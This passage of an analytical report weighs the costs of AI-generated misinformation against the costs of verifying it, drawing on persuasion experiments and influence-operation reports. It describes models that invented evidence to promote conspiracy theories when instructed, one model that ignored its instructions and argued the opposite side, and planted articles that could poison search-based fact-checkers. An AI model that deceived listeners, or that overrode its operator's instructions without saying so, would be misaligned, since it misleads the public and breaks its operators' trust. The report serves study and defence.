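AI checkers take their evidence from the web, where attackers can publish too. In Chen and colleagues' main test, each search returned the five most relevant documents. If a checker did the same for Eastmere, an attacker could put a hundred articles about the asthma admissions on sites that look like local newspapers. At the average price in *VEX-Bench*, the hundred articles would cost $1.45. The hospital's one statement would compete with them for the five places, and a checker that only counted sources would rate the rumour as well supported. The articles might also enter the training data for later models, making a checker more likely to accept the rumour even before it searched.

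The invented articles that Huang and colleagues collected suggest how convincing such material could look. The articles often named real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside nonexistent experts. A checker who confirms that the institution is real still doesn't know whether the quotation is real.

A checker can protect itself by giving more weight to sources with a good record. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of Li and Bakker's AI notes but only 1.6% of the human ones, and an attacker can't add articles to Reuters for a cent each. This works for subjects that Reuters covers, but for a rumour about Eastmere's water, the checker has to either trust the planted articles or admit that it doesn't know. Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well it would choose, because the irrelevant documents in tests like Chen and colleagues' weren't written to deceive.

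### Which way the ratio has moved

For old falsehoods that people keep repeating, $k$ has probably fallen. Someone has already done the hard part of the checking, and for a few cents a chatbot can now find the result and explain it to anyone who asks. Chatbots also help against private messages written for one reader. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. However, when participants knew which bot had answered, their reactions to Grok split along party lines. AI fact-checks also don't reach people who never ask for them.

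For new claims about subjects with plenty of public evidence, such as most claims about vaccines, both sides' costs have fallen enormously. The only direct measurement puts $k$ at about 12 for verification. Nobody measured the cost of the same work before AI, so it is unclear whether $k$ has risen or fallen. A large majority can afford verification either way. Li and Bakker's AI notes also outperformed human notes by some of their widest margins on health and conspiracy theories.

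$k$ has risen for claims about new, local or private matters. A model can generate the next Eastmere rumour for a fraction of a cent, but the work the hospital must do to refute it has hardly changed. $k$ may also have risen for fabricated images and recordings. AI writers flagged manipulated media about three times as often as human writers, which R Street Institute took as a sign of skill, but a system can flag something often without being right. Li and Bakker looked at how raters responded and found little or no AI advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

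The ratio is also high when the public will accept a correction only after people have approved it. On the figures above, human approval of a Community Note costs between 3.75 and 114 dollars and a false article costs 1.45 cents, so $k$ is between about 260 and 7,900. If only 2% of the falsehoods find an audience and defenders can tell which ones, the effective ratio falls to between 5 and 160. A 99% majority that commits all its resources could keep up at a ratio of 5 but not at 160. Whether it keeps up could therefore depend on how efficiently it uses its reviewers. X has already improved that efficiency by giving reviewers fewer bad notes to read.

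## Whether AI persuades people of false claims as well as true ones

Premise 4 is that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones. AI has made this easier to test, because an experimenter can have the same model argue for a claim with some listeners and against it with others. If two people argued the opposite sides instead, one might be the better speaker.

AI could plausibly be more persuasive when it argues for true claims, because strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. It could also plausibly be just as persuasive when it argues for false ones. A listener can't look up every fact during a conversation, so an invented fact may work as well as a real one, and a speaker who is free to invent facts can pick whatever sounds most convincing.

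### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The most direct test is by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for the theory with a randomly chosen half and against it with the rest. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. After the conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants rated their belief again.

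An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so a chatbot arguing against one was nearly always arguing for the truth.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. That difference could easily be chance. The results are consistent with anything from a one-point advantage for the truth to a four-point advantage for the conspiracy theory, so any average advantage for the truth is probably small. In a second experiment, with 814 participants and the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The ordinary model's safeguards rarely stopped it from trying to promote the theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

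In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion more often produced small changes, leaving people thinking the theory might have something to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since participants started at about 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. Small changes are also enough for an attacker who only wants people to be unsure.

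People did not clearly think less of the chatbot when it lied, either. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting chatbot as less adversarial than the debunking one, with stronger arguments and more new information, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. But when Costello and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot had slightly higher ratings.

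### When the model may use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9% when it argued for the theories and from 4.5% to 4.0% when it argued against them.

Promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Debunking still lowered it by 11.0 points, a drop not significantly different from those in the earlier experiments. So honesty removed most of the promoter's effect but little or none of the debunker's.

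Some of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the accuracy rule.

An AI could persuade people of a false claim using accurate statements, because true statements can mislead. Someone in Eastmere could say that the council changed the disinfectant, and that the hospital admitted more children with asthma in the three months afterwards than in the three months before. Both statements are true, since admissions rose from 31 to 33. Researchers call this use of true statements paltering. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, promoting a false claim raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points even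 in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker who tested each sentence of such a conversation would find little to correct, and would have to explain what the AI had left out.

The third experiment had no preregistered plan of its own, so Costello and colleagues label its results exploratory. They also present the accuracy rule as a proof of concept and don't claim it would stop a determined attacker. An attacker writes its own instructions and would leave the rule out. The rule protects people only if the developer builds it into the model in a way users can't override.

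### Models that refuse

The fourth experiment tested whether developers had done so. Its 1,272 participants each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced when it ran: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. All had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. This is what happened when Costello and colleagues told them to promote a conspiracy theory:

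| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

Three of the four models complied nearly every time. When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. In a simple average over the three, promotion raised belief by 20.1 points and debunking lowered it by 20.3, which is again close to equal. These changes were larger than GPT-4o's, so the more capable models seem to be more persuasive in both directions.

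GPT-5.2 openly declined in 15.6% of conversations, and in 62.5% it ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Participants assigned to hear a case for the conspiracy therefore usually heard one against it. This shows that a capable model can favour accurate beliefs in practice, but it doesn't protect the public much while other models of similar ability comply, because an attacker can use one of those instead. Newer models may also behave differently from all four.

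Refusals favour defenders. If every capable model refused to promote falsehoods, attackers would have to use weaker models, while defenders could use any model. But this gives developers a great deal of power, because a developer that can stop its model from arguing for a false claim could also stop it from arguing for a true one the developer dislikes.

### What people would tell others

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. These responses showed the clearest truth advantage in the four experiments. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points.

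Promotion had much less effect than debunking. Claude and Grok each raised the share of people who would publish a supporting post by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant effect, and Gemini's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Even counting only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted people's posts about three times as far as promotion did.

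Changes in belief can't explain the gap, because belief moved about as far in both directions. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, perhaps because sharing a falsehood can harm their reputation. If they behave the same way outside the experiment, fewer of an attacker's falsehoods will spread from person to person, so a smaller fraction will need an answer. But an attacker who publishes through its own accounts or talks to each target privately doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to share.

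Nobody in the experiment posted anything, because Costello and colleagues thought it would be unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories. They cite other research in which what people said they would share was a reasonable guide to what they did share.

### Questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories are unusual claims, and people who are unsure about one may be especially open to persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size.

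Participants first answered 30 questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Its answers to the first four questions gave it a good or bad track record, and the researchers used the fifth to test how much that record mattered.

In one of the four experiments, with 420 students, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, after participants had chosen the right one with 95% confidence on average. Among those who had not been told which earlier answers were right, 48% switched to the wrong answer if the assistant had been wrong all four times before. If it had been right all four times, 38% switched, though the difference may be due to chance. Both assistants were arguing for something false at that point,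 so the result shows that people had not learned which assistant to trust, not whether false claims persuade better than true ones.

Participants learned quickly when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, 67% followed the assistant with the good record and 21% followed the one with the bad record.

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) argues in *Language models are persuasive* that lying models will lose their influence because people will stop trusting them, just as nobody believes every book merely because books can contain facts. The experiments support him where people find out that they were misled. Without that feedback, however, participants often resisted a false answer but then trusted the same assistant on the next question. A chatbot user may eventually learn the answer to a physics puzzle but probably won't learn the truth about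 a secret meeting.

Jones and colleagues tested whether arguing for the truth made the assistant more persuasive by pooling 677 conversations in which it disagreed with the participant and its track record could not affect the comparison. The assistant won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the false one. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who began confident. The advantage was about one percentage point for people who began 50% confident and about 17 points for those who began 90% confident.

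Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance that a false argument would win over someone with the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. The chance that a true argument would win over someone with the wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confidently right probably know something that helps them spot a bad argument. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

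Conversation also seems necessary for true claims to persuade more than false ones. In the experiment with 420 students, true claims had an advantage only when the assistant had to explain itself and answer questions. Among participants who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer and received no feedback, 25% of those who disagreed with a true message switched to its answer, compared with 32% of those who disagreed with a false one.

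In the last experiment, human participants took the assistant's role. They persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The human advocates did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected. If lying is awkward for people but not for a model, AI removes one of the truth's natural advantages. There are too few data to be sure of this, since the truth's advantage over falsehood did not differ significantly between human advocates and GPT-5.

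Models can also have trouble defending false claims. Across the experiments, they gave up a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one in only one of 1,467. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most trouble. Jones and colleagues also warn that the true answer is usually the one a model would have given anyway. Some of the apparent truth advantage could therefore come from models arguing better for their default answers, and that part would disappear on subjects where those answers are wrong.

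### More claims, fewer of them accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Both methods worked by getting models to produce more information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

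That need not mean the inaccuracies persuaded people. In Stafford's account of the same experiments, a model's inaccuracy did not predict how persuasive it was, and telling models to persuade regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making as many factual claims as possible, which Stafford compares to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

Unlike an attacker, a defender can't accept this by-product. At worst, a defender who insisted on accuracy would have to give up the whole 51% gain. Each dollar the defender spent would then buy about two-thirds as much persuasion as the attacker's, so a cost ratio of 10 would act like one of about 15. The real loss is probably smaller, since the accuracy rule in Costello and colleagues' third experiment barely weakened debunking. But the gap could grow as training improves because, as Finnveden argued,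 it is easier to train a model to persuade than to train it to persuade only of true things.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could prepare in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. In conversations about British policy, AI changed people's attitudes more than any of the human groups did.

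Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could read its instructions, practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. A defender who wants to match an AI persuader therefore seems to need an AI as well, which fits Christiano's suggestion that defenders copy the procedure rather than the individual moves.

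Speed mattered because it let the AI make more claims, about 37 per conversation, against 12 when researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. The link between claims and persuasiveness is a correlation across a small number of groups, and the policy questions had no true answer to argue for, but it agrees with the results on conspiracy theories.

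*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did distinguish true claims from false ones. According to Jones and colleagues' summary, models convinced people of both more effectively than human participants did. AI therefore appears to make both lying and honest argument more effective.

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, the near-equality between true and false persuasion in these experiments may not hold for new rumours. The moon landing has decades of documents behind it, so a debunking chatbot has plenty of true claims to make. An honest chatbot discussing Eastmere's water has only the admission figures, the name of the disinfectant and perhaps a few general facts about asthma, while a dishonest one can invent 37 claims as easily as three. None of these experiments covered a subject with so little published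 evidence for the truth, which is where an attacker would have most reason to lie.

### What near-equality does to the cost ratio

In the contest formula, a truth advantage divides the cost ratio $k$. Dividing the effect of debunking by the effect of promotion gives a rough estimate of this advantage, which is 0.89 in Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 1.08 in the second, and 1.01 for the three compliant models in the fourth. A cost ratio of ten would therefore act like a ratio between about 9 and 11. The effects are measured in points of belief, not shares of attention, but no reasonable conversion would turn these figures into a large advantage for either side.

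Even among confident people, the truth advantage is small by comparison. At 90% confidence, Jones and colleagues' figures of 77% and 60% give a ratio of about 1.3, which would reduce a cost ratio of ten to about eight. The accuracy rule gives a larger ratio of 2.4, which would reduce ten to about four. A group the same size as its attacker would then get about 20% of the attention instead of 9%, and a 99% majority would get 96% instead of 91%. The calculation can't be applied to GPT-5.2, because instructing it to promote a conspiracy theory reduced belief in it.

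So premise 4 is roughly right for an AI that can lie to an unsure listener, and an attacker loses little persuasive power by lying. Defenders can't count on the truth to make up for a large difference in cost unless developers make the models more persuasive when they argue for true claims.

### Undoing the damage afterwards

Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have lied to them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant had been 49% sure that the government spread "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The first conversation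 raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

The correction worked better than research on how falsehoods keep influencing people after being corrected would suggest. This may be because it answered the exact claims each person had heard and invited them to reply.

The correction did not fully undo the attack. In the first experiment, people who heard only the debunking chatbot ended about 12 points below their starting belief, while those who heard the attack and then the correction ended about six points below. In the second, the figures were about 13 and three. The attack therefore still seems to have reduced the defender's effect by between six and ten points. The comparison is imperfect because the correction was limited to rebutting false claims, whereas the debunking chatbot could use any argument.

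The defender also had several advantages. It spoke within minutes of the attack, it had a full transcript, and the researchers had already told the listener to distrust the attacker. Nobody tested what happens when the attacker speaks last and tells the listener that the correction was part of the cover-up.

Still, it took one AI conversation to answer another. On a subject whose facts are well known, this puts the cost ratio near 1, provided the defender knows whom to talk to. Suppose an attacker has private conversations with 1,000 of Eastmere's 10,000 adults. If the hospital knows who they are, it needs 1,000 conversations to answer them. If it doesn't, it has to offer one to everybody, and the ratio rises to 10 even though each conversation costs both sides the same. The other 9,000 conversations would still do some good, since people who are confidently right are harder to mislead later.

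The attacker's gains may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. An attacker who wants a lasting change would have to repeat the persuasion, and a defender might have to as well. The fading would not matter to an attacker who wants to affect a vote next week. Costello and colleagues measured belief only in the same session, as did Jones and colleagues, so we can't tell from their work whether false beliefs fade faster than true ones.

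The participants in all of these experiments were also paid. In the 2026 policy experiments, a typical listener spent 14 minutes reading and answering a stranger's arguments, which Hackenburg and colleagues note is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Even if such a conversation would be persuasive, an attacker may not be able to get anyone to sit through it. Defenders may have the same difficulty, since the people most in need of a correction may be the least willing to hear one.

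Almost all of the conversations were also one-sided, with a single persuader and nobody to contradict it. In a public argument, by contrast, an attacker's claims and a defender's replies can reach the same listener together. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which AI models debated each other in front of a judge. The study found a stronger truth advantage in this setting, and more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. When a single model argued its case alone, greater skill weakened the truth advantage. Defenders therefore have good reason to insist on taking part in conversations that an attacker with a capable model has good reason to keep private.

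## Estimates of the offence-defence balance and evidence from real campaigns

Outside the laboratory, attackers have to find an audience, and defenders have to decide which of many campaigns to answer. Many researchers have predicted which side AI will favour under these conditions, but few have measured its effect.

### Different ways to measure the balance

The American political scientist Robert Jervis started the theory of the offence-defence balance in 1978, as a way to judge how likely states are to go to war. In this theory, states have more to gain by attacking when a new weapon helps attackers more than defenders. A rule of thumb for land wars is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Many specialists believe that attackers have the advantage on computer networks, but they have never reached a consensus.

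Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the balance can mean what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far one side can coerce the other, or how much trouble defence causes, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Even spending is hard to estimate, and the figures Lohn cites for the cost of offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million.

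These measures can give different results in an information contest. Suppose an attacker spends ten dollars spreading the rumour about Eastmere's water, the hospital spends 2,000 dollars answering it, and three families drink bottled water for a week. The attacker has a 200 to 1 advantage in cost but has done almost no damage. But if the hospital then pays someone to read the parents' groups every morning, the attacker has imposed a burden that could last for years.

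Lohn doubts that anyone could define a single offence-defence balance, or that doing so would be useful. He thinks it is better to ask which way AI shifts the balance. The cost ratio from *VEX-Bench* measures only relative spending.

### Predictions about which side AI favours

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop than defensive ones. Someone spreading disinformation can exploit an existing weakness with tools anybody can get, while defenders have to notice subtle anomalies, keep up with opponents who adapt, and make their defences work across several platforms.

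Corsi and colleagues then examined the features of AI that matter for disinformation, most of which help both sides. A model with extensive medical knowledge can write false health advice that looks authentic even to professionals, but it can also catch subtle errors in such advice. Attackers can retrain an openly available model to remove its filters, and defenders can retrain one to recognise a new tactic. The case for an offensive advantage therefore depends mainly on coordination, since an attacker can act alone while defence takes many organisations. Corsi and colleagues offer no measurements, but they call the overall balance unclear and expect AI to favour attackers in some fields and defenders in others.

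They also suggest that tight control over who can use a model could limit attacks, however capable the model is. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows a difficulty with this. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort also used Chinese models running on the operators' own machines, where OpenAI could not have blocked their use.

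The opposing case is that new technology rarely shifts the offence-defence balance much. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The share of people killed in war shows no clear long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. One explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must keep other hackers out, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes it harder for attackers to keep what they have taken.

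The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because many things besides weapons affect the number of deaths in war. The balance could shift a lot without changing the trend in deaths. For example, castles favoured defenders until cannons made them obsolete. The explanation also fits some attackers better than others. A government that spreads falsehoods abroad still needs its own citizens to believe certain things, and a newspaper that lies has a reputation to lose. Whoever invented the Eastmere rumour from an anonymous account has no such beliefs or reputation to protect, so defenders have nothing to attack in return.

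Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took a position between these two when GPT-3 was still a recent model. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving societies somewhat worse at forming accurate beliefs. An AI system can learn what persuades people from millions of conversations, which gives it much faster feedback than any earlier propagandist had. Kokotajlo called his forecast speculative and did not rule out a more extreme outcome. The forecast is also hard to test, because nobody can distinguish a slight decline from no decline without regularly measuring how accurate people's beliefs are.

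### What experts say when asked

Experts have become more pessimistic about the information environment. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, surveys researchers every year. According to its *Trust Under Threat* (2025), 72% of 438 researchers in 76 countries expected the information environment to get worse, up from 63% in 2024 and 54% in 2023. In the next survey, three in four of 470 experts in 71 countries expected it to worsen over the following year (IPIE, 2026). Unaccountable platforms were still their biggest concern, but concern about generative AI was growing.

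For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) invited 454 specialists to take part in a survey between July 2025 and March 2026, and 54 did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the specialists gave deepfake video an average threat rating of 6.19 and AI-written text 5.57. For health, they considered text the greatest threat, though the sample was too small to be confident of the order. 78% chose election interference by deepfake video as one of the most urgent risks. Of five possible defences, they rated technical detection the least effective, at 4.57 out of 7.

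These answers are judgements, mostly from people who work on the problem and chose to reply. The response rate was only 17% among the researchers IPIE approached in 2025 and 12% among those Loth and colleagues approached. None of the questions was about the offence-defence balance. An expert could rate deepfake video as extremely threatening and still believe that defenders can stop it with few resources.

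Experience may also affect the answers. *On the same page* (Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost a hundred academics, journalists and fact-checkers in Europe. The fact-checkers were more confident than the others that they could deal with AI-generated disinformation. They may know better what their tools can do, or find it hard to admit that their own work is failing.

*Industrialized Deception* (2026) cites computer scientist Emilio Ferrara's argument that verifying content has become prohibitively expensive compared with generating it, so trust no longer makes economic sense. The prices in *VEX-Bench* support the claim that verification costs more, but not that the cost is prohibitive, since a newspaper could afford to spend 18 cents checking each article its readers ask about.

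### A propaganda site before and after AI

A Russian influence operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news site and used invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. On about 20 September, they began using a GPT-3 model from OpenAI to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, and one article included a note that its tone was cynical about the US government and NATO, as requested.

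In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch as a rare chance to study a real campaign before and after it adopted AI. They collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. With AI, the site covered a wider range of topics and published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months earlier in the year. They chose those months as the baseline because output had dropped just before the switch, so a comparison with those weeks would have exaggerated AI's effect.

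They then had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier laboratory experiment, similarly found that GPT-3 could be as persuasive as real propaganda under certain conditions, with some human editing.

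DC Weekly produced more articles without becoming noticeably less convincing. If its budget stayed the same, the cost of each article fell by about 58%. But Wack and colleagues did not know what the operators spent, and could not rule out other changes at the same time. Before using AI, the operators had also been copying and pasting articles, which already cost very little. AI's main contribution may have been to let them rewrite mainstream outlets' stories with a pro-Russian slant, which they could not do by copying.

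Most of DC Weekly's articles were there to make the site look real, which lent credibility to more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. A fact-checker therefore had to refute a dozen or so stories, rather than 22,889 articles. If attackers generally use AI to produce filler that makes a few important lies more credible, counting everything they publish will make the defender's task look much larger than it is.

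The site was also easy to replace. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and within months several near-identical sites had appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities. Wack and colleagues measured how people responded to the articles when given them to read, but not how many people found the articles on their own or what those readers believed afterwards.

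### How many people the campaigns reach

OpenAI publishes reports on the influence operations it finds among its users. It rates their impact from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. A Category 1 operation stayed on one platform and did not spread. A Category 3 operation used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people, and a Category 4 operation reached mainstream media.

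| Operation | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", about the arrest of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; posts with fewer than ten reactions; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles for African readers | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, others with almost none; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
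| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", apparently linked to China | One platform, with no sign of spread | 1 |

The first two cases come from the February 2026 report, the Burke Institute case from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and the fourth from a separate OpenAI report. In an earlier report, described by The Decoder, no operation had rated above 2. The higher ratings since then don't necessarily mean that campaigns are becoming more effective, because the scale is based on where a story travels. An article on a regional news site gets a 4 even if hardly anyone reads it.

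The two highest-rated operations failed on social media but succeeded by placing articles in outlets that already had readers. Many of the African articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name and no credible evidence that he exists. An editor who searched the university library's catalogue would have found nothing by him. That check takes a few minutes and would have stopped all of them, with far less work than refuting them after publication.

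The Argentine operation also ran groups of fake accounts. Some wrote articles and others commented on them, to make it look as if the public cared. The instructions called for each account to post 20 times a day. AI makes it easy to give such accounts different voices, but these mostly talked to one another.

Another of OpenAI's cases comes close to a natural experiment. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them posted by different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. All six tweets took the same effort to write, but an attacker with only small accounts would need about 2,600 tweets with 57 views each to match the most popular one.

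Attackers therefore pay for much more than text. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for political campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large events. The budget for the most ambitious was up to $600,000 a year. The Chinese effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. AI does little to reduce many of these costs, so they limit how high the cost ratio can go.

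The Burke Institute is an example of what a patient attacker might build. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI reviewed 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute had few readers, but audience figures from its first 18 months are a poor measure of its value to its operators, who could use it for years as an apparently respectable source.

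### Whether demand limits misinformation

In 2023 the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. They said there was already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, and that most people saw little of it. In their view, demand limits how much people consume. The few people who consume a lot of it seek it out, often because it fits their politics or because they distrust institutions, so making more of it would change little. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make a large difference, or that better quality would, since people could already produce convincing fakes.

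Suppose 100 people in Eastmere like to read about cover-ups, and each reads five such stories a week. Together they read 500 a week, whether attackers write 1,000 or a million. An attacker who writes more may take readers from other attackers, but the town as a whole is no more misled.

The evidence from campaigns mostly fits this argument. In the Rybar tweets, audience size depended on who posted, and most of the operations OpenAI found had hardly any audience even though they could generate as much text as they wanted. After the 2024 elections, Meta said that AI content had made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated. That figure excludes anything the fact-checkers never checked, and image and video generators have improved a great deal since.

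Attackers can get around the limit in at least three ways. One is to reach an audience that came for something else, as the two operations that planted news articles did. Readers of a Ghanaian news site, for example, had no particular demand for Russian propaganda.

An attacker can also buy attention. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used paid advertisements to find young Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a receptionist flirted with them, then passed them on to human scammers, who demanded ever larger payments. The scammers' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this. A fraudster needs only a few people to believe a lie, so limited public demand for misinformation offers little protection against fraud.

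The third way is conversation. Simon and colleagues wrote before the large experiments in which AI changed people's minds through dialogue. The effects were much larger than someone sceptical of personalised messages might have expected. Chatbots may also answer questions about the news using pages that attackers planted, which exploits people's demand for accurate information. None of the campaigns described here shows either method working on a large scale.

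Large numbers of falsehoods might also do harm by tiring people out. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 people judged whether news items were real or fake. They spotted 71.2% of the fakes among their first ten judgements, but 60.9% between their 21st and 30th. If this decline held outside the study, flooding people with falsehoods would work even though each one had few readers. But participants made fewer than five judgements each on average, so the later figure comes from the minority who kept going, and they may have differed from everyone else. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory.

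### Whether falsehoods spread faster than truths

If people prefer to share falsehoods, they do some of the attackers' distribution for them. The best-known evidence is a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They followed about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false and that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so human users were responsible for the difference.

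The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined. Fact-checkers skip most true news because it is too dull or obvious, and most falsehoods because they are too obscure, so the results may not apply to news in general.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021 and found that true and false stories spread in nearly the same way when their cascades were the same size. False stories had passed through longer chains of people mostly because their cascades were larger, and large cascades differ from small ones whatever they are about. False stories seem to spread by the same process as true ones, but each person who sees one is somewhat more likely to pass it on.

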